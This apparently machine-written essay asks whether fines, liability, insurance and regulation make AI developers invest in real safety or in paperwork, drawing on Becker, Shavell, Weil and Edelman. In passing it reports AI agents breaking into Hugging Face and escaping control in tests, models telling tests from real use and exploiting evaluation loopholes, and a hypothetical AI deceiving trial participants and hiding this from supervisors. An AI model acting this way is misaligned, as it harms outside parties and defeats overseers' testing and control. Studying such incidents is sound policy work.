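# Does the threat of enforcement change how much AI developers invest in safety?

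## What AI developers stand to lose, and what counts as safety investment

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or its developer breaks safety rules, governments can fine the developer, courts can order it to change how it works, regulators can take its products off the market, and injured people can sue it. Lawmakers justify such penalties partly as a deterrent, on the theory that companies will do more to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it. People disagree about whether AI developers respond by doing more real safety work or mainly by producing documents that look like it.

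The dispute is sharpest over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it law. The best-known of these laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which set penalties for breaching safety duties.

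Good evidence on the question is scarce because developers publish little about what they spend on safety, and the effect of a legal threat is hard to isolate. A threat almost always coincides with other pressures, such as newspaper stories, worried customers and unhappy staff, and sometimes the engineers had already planned the fix.

### Four kinds of threat

A fine, or civil penalty, is money a company pays the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone can prove a loss. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in which its experimental AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; he is seeking $2,500 per proven violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

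An injunction, a court order to change conduct, limits a company's freedom to run its own business. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta also asks the court for an injunction to make OpenAI stop practices he considers unlawful. How much an injunction burdens a company depends on its terms. A duty to isolate every test environment from the internet, for instance, could slow research for as long as the order lasts.

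Regulators can also block a product or force its withdrawal. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. The developer's losses start as soon as the product is withdrawn, while a fine may take years to arrive.

Damages are payments to people whom a product has harmed. Megan Garcia, for example, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Liability is the legal duty to pay damages. It applies either whenever the product causes the harm (strict liability) or only when the company took too little care (negligence).

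Who enforces the law also matters. A regulator or attorney general can demand documents before going to court, and can act on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone in particular. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, about six weeks before it sued. That power has limits in practice, since the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered mostly with public material and redacted messages. Public enforcers also choose their cases, and a change of government or a small budget can leave a law unused. Private claimants can sue without anyone's permission, but they generally have to show that they were injured themselves. Their lawyers are often paid a share of the award, so they favor cases with large losses and an identifiable victim. Few private suits are brought over risks that are spread thinly across millions of people or have not yet caused harm.

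Researchers distinguish two ways these threats may work. If OpenAI changes its testing because California sued it, that is specific deterrence, in which a firm responds to being inspected, sued or punished itself. If Google changes its testing because it watched the OpenAI case and expects it could be next, that is general deterrence. Governments rely heavily on general deterrence because they can pursue only a few companies, but it is much harder to observe. A developer that invests early enough avoids both the accident and the lawsuit, so a shortage of lawsuits doesn't show whether developers are responding to the threat or ignoring it.

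### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a developer uses, and the delays and lost sales it accepts, to make harm less likely. Paper compliance, also called compliance theater, means producing the documents, policies or audits that a rule requires without reducing the risk the rule is meant to address. The same safety framework is part of a safety investment if it leads managers to postpone a launch, but paper compliance if no manager ever consults it.

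Spending is an imperfect measure of safety investment because the total depends on which expenses are counted. Some researchers have proposed that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use, but some expenses that could count toward that target also serve the business. Security engineers who stop thieves from copying a model protect both the public and the company's trade secrets, and filters that keep a chatbot polite make it easier to sell. Spending can also rise because salaries or legal bills rose, which doesn't make an accident less likely.

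Counting staff avoids some of these problems but has others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for company metrics, lists researcher headcount among the figures that are relatively easy to collect, though it proposes using them to track how much of AI research has been automated. Headcount doesn't measure whether the safety team can stop a release, and it is becoming a weaker measure of effort as models do more of the work. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). A safety team of constant size may therefore be doing far more than it did a year ago, or far less than the company's capability teams.

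Developers have started to publish numbers on their use of computing power, or compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also reports. The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic cautioned, as IT之家 notes, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not represent the whole safety effort.

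In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI developer and shows that compute and safety may be only loosely connected. In the model's main scenario, half of what the developer learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half depends on compute, with diminishing returns. As a result, doubling the share of compute devoted to safety from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The scenario rests on assumptions, as Gan acknowledges, but nobody has better numbers. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can itself advance capabilities. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is one example.

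Pledges of compute also need careful reading. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that date, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The pledged amount stayed fixed while the company kept buying chips. If a developer's total compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 total is only one fortieth of its 2026 total.

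Outside auditing could make such figures more trustworthy, up to a point. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job their chips run, with enough detail for auditors to sort the jobs into categories. They concede that the basic version would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size would matter little in their example, where capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, but it could easily hide a change in a safety share that is itself only a few percent.

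Delay sets back a company in a race, so it is an attractive measure of safety investment. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 6 percent because the two have different bases. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety.

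Delay is hard to assess as a safety investment because outsiders can see a pause but have to take the reason for it on trust. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models, quotes online critics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard explanation for training runs that were going badly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Those later launches had no public date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay.

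When a developer removes a feature or closes it to some users, the change is at least easy to verify, and the developer may lose sales. But it gives up little if few people used the feature. Users may also move to a less careful competitor, in which case the developer loses business without making the public safer.

The remaining measure is how the models behave, which comes closest to what the public cares about. Testers can record how often a model gives dangerous help or takes actions that nobody authorized. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good score may be a poor guide to how they behave outside the test. Tests of released products also miss what happens before release. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments with its models.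 The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions, so tests of the public ChatGPT would not have given warning of the attack.

Companies' internal figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems had blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. The rate could be that low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most of what it should have caught.

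Announcements are the easiest sign of safety investment to count, but they deserve the least weight. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents, each represented by one media article, and sorted the reported responses by type. They state that a report of a restriction, lawsuit or commitment does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

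### The missing comparison

Suppose a developer tightens its testing a month after somebody sues it. Attributing the change to the lawsuit would require knowing what the developer would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Press coverage, customer pressure, staff protests and existing plans could each have produced the same change.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites two developments: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities in the company's safety framework. Neither is a legal threat. But the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) also mentions a threat of Senate action by Bernie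 Sanders, and 刘 adds a British government report on unauthorized actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, departures among OpenAI's managers, and investors disappointed by its revenue growth. California announced its investigation only in September, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the slowdown. The expectation of one might have contributed, since OpenAI could have foreseen legal action once its software had broken into another firm's computers.

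Anthropic, a partial comparison, operated under much the same laws and saw no need to slow down, even though in July it had disclosed three intrusions of its own during safety tests. The general legal climate was evidently not enough to make a developer pause. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's greater legal exposure played a part, because the breach both increased that exposure and strengthened the technical case for caution.

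An observer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a law for safeguards that developers added for other reasons. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. California enacted SB 53 the same year, so the timing could make the safeguards look like a response to the law.

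### Four tests

No single episode can settle what a developer would have done otherwise, but four questions help to sort stronger evidence from weaker.

1. Did the change follow the threat in time?
2. Did firms under no threat make it too?
3. Was it costly?
4. Did independent measurement find less risk?

Timing is mostly useful for ruling out explanations, as with California's lawsuit and the August pause. It should be measured from when the company could first expect enforcement, which may be long before a judge or regulator acts.

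The best way to estimate what a firm would have done without the threat is to compare it with firms that weren't threatened. If they made the same change, something other than the threat probably caused it. This comparison is hard to make among frontier developers because there are few of them and they sell in the same markets under the same laws, so a developer that nobody has sued may also be responding to the threat. Comparisons are cleaner in older industries where a rule covered some firms but not others.

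How much a developer gives up helps to separate safety investment from paper compliance. In Gan's model, a developer can take extra safety compute from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then slows down. Halving the research share in the main scenario delays the end of an 18-month development period by 4.1 months. A company that accepts a loss like this is doing more than issuing a policy. But this test can undervalue cheap fixes and overvalue paperwork, which can be very expensive. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was tightening internet access from its test environments, and a measure like that may remove more risk per dollar than a large research program.

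Independent measurement is the most demanding of the four and the one AI developers can currently satisfy least often. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can check figures such as its compute shares. The California case shows why such access is needed. OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. A fall in the number of publicly disclosed incidents could therefore mean either that agents had become safer or that fewer incidents were being disclosed.

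## The view that credible penalties produce real safety work

People who expect penalties to work assume that a company will pay to prevent an accident if the accident would cost it more than prevention, whatever its managers personally think about AI risk. The law professor Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers take too many risks because other people would bear much of the harm, and that the most direct remedy is to make developers pay for it. The theory behind his argument began with the economics of crime.

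### From crime to accidents

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) proposed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. He wrote that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, but "their benefits and costs differ." He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and he did not assume that offenders calculate perfectly.

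On this theory, a government can deter an offense by making punishment more likely or harsher. For someone indifferent to risk, only the expected penalty matters, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters as much as a 1 percent chance of a $10 million fine. The second policy uses fewer resources, because detection takes the time of police and judges, while a fine only transfers money. But Becker cited studies of serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the size of the punishment. He inferred that offenders tend to like risk, and he noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh. If companies respond in the same way, frequent investigations may deter them more than a very large maximum fine that they don't expect to pay.

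Most AI harms would be accidents rather than crimes, and the economist Shavell (1983) developed the corresponding theory for accidents in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, the amount that minimized its total costs would also be best for society. Shavell argued that companies spend less than this because victims may not sue, for instance when they cannot trace the harm to its source, and because the company may not have enough money to pay.

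### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. A developer chooses its safety spending, x, to minimize

x + p(x) · q · F

where p(x) is the chance that its system causes a serious harm, q is the chance that the developer has to pay if that happens, and F is the amount it would pay. The harm would cost the public 10,000, or $10 billion. Suppose that p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/50). With no safety spending the chance of harm is then 10 percent, and every additional 35 of spending halves it.

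The developer keeps spending as long as another million reduces its expected penalty by more than a million. At spending level x, one more million reduces the expected penalty by 0.002 · e^(−x/50) · q · F. Setting this equal to 1 gives the developer's best choice, x = 50 · ln(0.002 · q · F), or zero if that is negative.

| What the developer expects to pay if harm occurs (q · F) | Safety spending | Remaining chance of harm | Expected harm to the public |
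|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 150 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 35 | 5% | 500 |
| 500 or less | 0 | 10% | 1,000 |

A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm spends about 115 million less on safety than one that expects to pay for all of it, and the public's expected loss rises by 450 million. If the developer expects to pay 500 million or less for the harm, the first million spent on safety would save it no more than a million, so it spends nothing. In this example, a legislature that raised the expected payment from 100 million to 400 million would get no extra safety. The exact threshold comes from the invented formula, and a developer with some very cheap fixes available would probably make them anyway. The formula also leaves out the reasons that customers and staff give real companies to be careful.

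The formula also generously assumes that the developer can reduce its expected penalty only by making harm less likely. In practice, reducing q or F may be cheaper. In material for a model liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accuses frontier developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. Such a contract would lower the developer's expected penalty without making the system safer.

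### What the argument needs

If nobody can trace the harm to the developer, q falls toward zero. Weil thinks AI harms are often easier to trace than climate harms. Nobody can link a particular flood to a particular ton of carbon dioxide, which is why economists prefer to tax emissions, but many AI harms would involve an identifiable system and company. He concedes that election interference would rarely support a lawsuit, and that some causal chains are too long for a court to handle. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous product to stay ahead. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but nobody could plausibly hold it liable.

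The developer must also be able to pay, because increasing a judgment beyond what the developer owns adds no deterrence.

Penalties have to arrive soon enough to affect decisions. If managers discount future costs at 10 percent a year, a payment of 1,000 due in ten years counts as about 386 today. In the worked example, this is below the threshold, and safety spending falls from 35 to zero. The law also has to be clear early because, as Weil writes, "it is the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" that influences companies. He would therefore rather have legislatures than courts change the rules. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts cannot credibly announce a policy in advance and can only decide the cases that come to them. If AI advanced very quickly, the first judgments might come too late to slow anyone down.

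Finally, taking care has to cost the developer less than leaving the market. A developer that expects to pay for the full harm of 10,000 faces a total cost of about 200, with 150 for safety and 50 in remaining expected damages. If the product would earn less than 200, the developer will drop it. Weil regards this as the right outcome, because the product's risks would then exceed its benefits. He is more worried that developers might relocate. He notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they could still be liable wherever their systems hurt people, but that victims might be unable to collect from a company with few assets in their country.

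### Strict liability and negligence

Lawmakers who want developers to pay for harm must choose between strict liability, under which developers pay for all the harm they cause, and negligence, under which they pay only if they were careless. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, shows that both rules lead to the same level of care if courts have perfect information. In the worked example, a developer under strict liability chooses a level of 150 because that minimizes the sum of safety spending and expected damages. Under negligence, a well-informed court would set the standard of care at 150, and the developer would meet it because it would then owe no damages.

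The rules differ in who bears the remaining risk. After the developer spends 150, the public still faces an expected loss of 50. Under strict liability the developer pays for that too, so releasing the product costs it 200. Under negligence it pays only 150 and the victims bear the rest. A developer that expected to earn 180 from the product would therefore release it under negligence but not under strict liability, even though the total cost is 200 either way. Shavell's general result is that negligence can secure the right level of care but leads companies to do too much of the risky activity.

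Weil illustrates the gap with a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. He expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have trained and released a poorly understood AI system. If OpenAI ran all the usual tests before a release and somebody then got around the safeguards to run a huge scam, the company would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

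Under negligence law, companies also have no legal reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe or evaluate. Weil considers this decisive for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. A duty of reasonable care would push developers to adopt established practices. Strict liability, which makes them pay for harm regardless of fault, would also give them a reason to look for better ones. US courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat the development of poorly understood AI systems the same way.

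The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot realistically prove negligence when only the developer has the facts about a model's design and training. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars of accident law accept this premise and conclude that strict liability is justified. He objects that they overlook the cost of insurance. He argues that strict liability would duplicate much existing coverage and could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if their insurance costs rose by more than the added safety was worth to them.

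The worked example shows that negligence has a further advantage when enforcement is imperfect. Suppose the developer expects to pay for only half the harm, or 5,000. Under strict liability it would spend about 115 on safety. Under negligence it could do the same, at a total cost of about 165 including expected damages, or it could spend 150 and owe nothing, so it would spend 150. The advantage disappears if enforcement is much weaker. At an expected payment of 1,000, spending less than the standard requires would cost only about 85 in total, so the developer would ignore the standard. The advantage also depends on the court knowing that 150 is the right figure. Shavell finds that when courts make modest errors in judging how careful a company was, companies tend to spend more than they should, to avoid being wrongly found negligent. That might be tolerable for AI, but a court that accepted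 the industry's habits as reasonable care would make the opposite error and require too little.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. In Shavell's version of the model, the developer pays the value of the harm or of its assets, whichever is smaller. In the worked example, a developer with assets of 1,000 that is certain to face a lawsuit spends about 35 on safety whether the potential harm is 10,000 or 100,000. For a harm of 100,000, it ought to spend about 265. Once the potential harm is enough to bankrupt it, the company has, in Weil's words, "no further reason to care about additional increases in the potential harm."

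*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from studies of environmental liability. It also describes an opposing effect. If a company is likely to go bankrupt after an accident, the money it spends on prevention is partly money it would otherwise have lost to its victims, so prevention costs it less than it appears to. In theory, such a company could even be too careful. But this effect is weak when the accident is very unlikely, so it adds little incentive to prevent rare catastrophes.

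Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that covered the whole harm of 10,000, and could see how much the developer spent on safety, would charge a premium of about 1,000 if the developer spent nothing and about 50 if it spent 150. The developer would again find it cheapest to spend 150, and would pay for its risks every year instead of only after a disaster. The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. The law also has to keep the liability in place. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, criticized a draft report to California's government for suggesting that insurance could work alone.

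If the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, it must charge them the same premium. A developer then saves nothing by being careful, and in the worked example it would spend nothing on safety. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout finds examples of insurers that prevented it by auditing customers and paying for safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) still prefers insurers to safety auditors whom developers choose for themselves, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

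Insurance also has an upper limit, which Trout puts at about $20 billion for a single company. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the difference, with riskier companies paying larger shares. They would then have a reason to watch one another and to share safety tools that are hard to sell. A developer might take more risks if its rivals were going to cover part of the cost, but Friedman replies that rivals could be made to contribute only after the responsible company had exhausted its own resources. Today victims absorb the losses that a developer cannot pay, and they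 have much less influence over it than its competitors do.

### Damages for near misses

No one could sue an AI developer after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might still destroy the courts or kill too many people for compensation to be possible. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of this kind. If he is right, even a legal system that compensated every victim it could would hold developers liable for only a small part of that expected harm.

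He proposes making them pay earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the victims. The amount would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could qualify if a jury concluded that the same behavior might have done far more damage elsewhere.

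Weil illustrates the calculation with an imaginary AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

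Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one victim's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the harm to this victim, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the victim's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1; if they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this figure over all compensable harms. A developer therefore gains little by preventing small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place, unless it prevents every accident that could lead to a lawsuit.

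The clinical trial example doesn't account for the chance that the system never fails in this visible way. If the chance of such a failure was only one in ten before release, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion, or $200 million, and would still underinvest in safety. The formula can correct for this if C_T is the harm expected before release, because a smaller C_T makes each award larger. But Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which would remove the correction.

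The awards this correction requires may be too large to pay. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With Trout's limit of $20 billion, that is $20 trillion, enough to cover another pandemic, but with only ten near misses per catastrophe it is $200 billion. Nobody knows the true ratio. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might give no warning, and Weil accepts that his proposal would fail in that case.

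American courts would also have to change their practice considerably. They generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, are wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss, and have never based an award on harm that did not occur. Juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which experts cannot do confidently. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. But he limits that advantage by instructing the jury to base the formula on the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated before release, and not to raise it because something later went wrong.

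### Rules that apply before harm

A safety rule can avoid these difficulties because a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. The developer's ability to pay for a catastrophe then matters much less, and no victim has to trace the harm to its source. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own for frontier AI and "in certain respects perverse", because society relies so heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing those risks.

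Shavell objects to relying on rules alone because regulators know less than companies about the risks each company creates. Suppose one developer could cause a harm of 2,000 and another a harm of 18,000. With the same invented formula, they ought to spend about 69 and 179 on safety. A regulator that knew only the average would require 150 from both, which is too much for the first and too little for the second. Liability can reduce the shortfall. If the riskier developer expected to pay for 70 percent of the harm it caused, it would spend about 161, more than the rule required. Shavell concludes that governments should usually combine liability with regulation, and can then set a somewhat lower standard than they would with regulation alone. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets small enough compared with the harm, liability adds nothing and governments have to rely entirely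 on regulation.

Regulators may also know things about a company's risks that the company doesn't. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that a rule can correct for companies that underestimate their own risks, which no penalty will do if managers are convinced they will never pay it.

Both considerations apply to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their systems than any government does, which favors liability, but they could cause far more harm than they could pay for, which favors rules. Weil puts more weight on the developers' knowledge. He argues that companies that expected to pay for harm would probably adopt any obviously worthwhile precaution without being ordered to, and that no regulator could write rules that would make very capable AI safe. Anthropic also opposed detailed rules when California was debating SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill. In a letter that Weil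 quotes, it asked lawmakers to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement." But the company wanted developers to be liable only if a catastrophe had happened and their precautions had fallen short of best practice. Weil objects that current best practice may not be good enough, and that the threat of a lawsuit can't deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to sue.

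His own preferred scheme includes a strict requirement that developers carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this insurance at an affordable price nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to release the system.

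## The view that enforcement mostly produces paperwork

A company can lower its expected penalty by being careful or by looking careful. People who expect enforcement to produce mostly paperwork argue that looking careful is usually cheaper, because judges and regulators can easily check that a policy exists but struggle to tell whether it makes accidents less likely. Their evidence comes mainly from employment and privacy law, where companies have had years or decades to adapt.

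### How a company's policies become the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman built the best-known version of this argument. In *Working Law* (2016) she asked why racial and sexual inequality persisted in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. She concluded that employers had gradually come to define what the Act required of them, a process she called legal endogeneity. In *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, Waldman (2020), a law professor who applies her theory to privacy, describes the process roughly as follows:

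1. Legislators pass a vague law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination without defining it or telling employers how to prevent it.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers work out what the law means for their employer, and tend to treat it as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They write policies, run training, set up complaint procedures and appoint diversity officers. Other employers copy them.
4. Employees with a complaint go to these offices first, so the employer's own staff decide what counts as discrimination from day to day.
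5. If an employee sues anyway, the employer's lawyers cite the procedures in its defense. The argument shifts from how the employer treated the employee to whether it had the right procedures.
6. Judges at first only mention the procedures, later treat them as relevant evidence, and finally accept their existence as proof that the employer obeyed the law.

The Supreme Court gave employers a further reason to adopt such procedures. In 1986 it suggested that a good complaint procedure could help shield an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998 it made this a formal defense. Some lower courts then required very little of the procedures. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman who accused her supervisor of harassment pointed out that under her employer's policy she was supposed to report it to that same supervisor, and that the policy included no promise of protection from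 retaliation. The court wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It counted an opinion as deferential if the judge inferred from a company's policies that the company had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the policies worked. In the trial courts, deference rose from between 20 and 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

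*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same opinions to study who won. Each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate.

The judges may have decided for the employer first and cited its policies afterward. Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out, but two of their results suggest it is not the whole explanation. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. A larger problem for the paperwork view is that they did not measure discrimination itself, so some of the policies that judges accepted with little scrutiny may have worked.

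A jury deciding whether an AI developer had been careless would see similar material, such as a safety framework, test reports and signed approvals. If jurors accepted these documents without asking whether they reduced the risk, negligence law would reward developers for producing them.

### Privacy law and the company's own risk

Waldman sees the same process under way in privacy law. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires companies to build in privacy "by design and by default" but doesn't explain how. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to give consumers "adequate" notice but has no general definition of adequate, and it has brought only about ten privacy cases a year. Companies therefore have years to settle on their own interpretation before a court offers another.

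People who handle compliance tend to choose an approach that protects the company. For example, a privacy impact assessment is a study of how a planned product could harm its users, but a company concerned mainly with its own legal risk can use it as a record to show investigators. One corporate lawyer told Waldman that many privacy programs he had seen were "more based on organizational risks, like the risk of a fine or lawsuits." A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

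Waldman's best documented example is an outside assessment of Google. In 2011, the FTC ordered the company to set up a privacy program and have an independent assessor review it every two years. In the first report, the assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. Waldman read a redacted copy, which may have left out other evidence. But the order let the assessor rely on statements from Google's management, so the assessor could issue a favorable report without anyone examining the products independently.

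He conducted few interviews, and he acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard to protect users. He also accepts that the GDPR's maximum fine, 4 percent of a company's global revenue, makes executives take privacy seriously. But he argues that the fine directs their attention to the company's risk of punishment, which they can reduce without making users any safer.

### When documents cost less than safety

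The example from the previous section illustrates how strong this incentive might be. All amounts are again invented and in millions of dollars. A developer could cause a harm of 10,000. If it is certain to pay for that harm, it spends about 150 on safety. Now suppose it can spend 10 on policies and audit reports that do nothing for safety but sometimes persuade a court that it was careful. When the court is persuaded, the developer pays nothing for the harm.

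| How often courts accept the documents | Documents | Safety spending | Expected damages | Developer's total cost | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer buys none | 0 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Half the time | 10 | 115 | 50 | 175 | 100 |
| Nine times in ten | 10 | 35 | 50 | 95 | 500 |

When courts accept the documents nine times in ten, the developer saves 105 by buying them, and the public's expected loss rises tenfold. The developer would pay up to about 115 for them, so a large compliance budget is not in itself a sign of safety. It still spends 35 on safety because courts sometimes reject the documents. If courts judged instead whether the risk had fallen, the documents would save the developer nothing, and it would go back to spending 150 on safety.

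Food makers faced a similar choice when the United States required them to declare sesame, a common allergen. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more products then listed sesame as an ingredient, because regulators were less likely to penalize an unnecessary declaration than a missing one. The labels complied with the law, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods to choose from.

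### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026) also model the customer in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, which builds it into its own work, as a hospital might build one into its records system. A regulator penalizes the vendor when harm occurs and evidence of it comes to light, but makes no choices of its own.

The vendor moves first. It chooses how much mitigation to do, m, and how open to inspection its system will be, a. The deployer buys only if a reaches a fixed minimum, such as the documentation that its purchasing rules demand. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, w. With most constants set to 1, as in the paper's numerical example, the vendor minimizes

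a²/2 + m²/2 + (0.6 − m) · (v + A)

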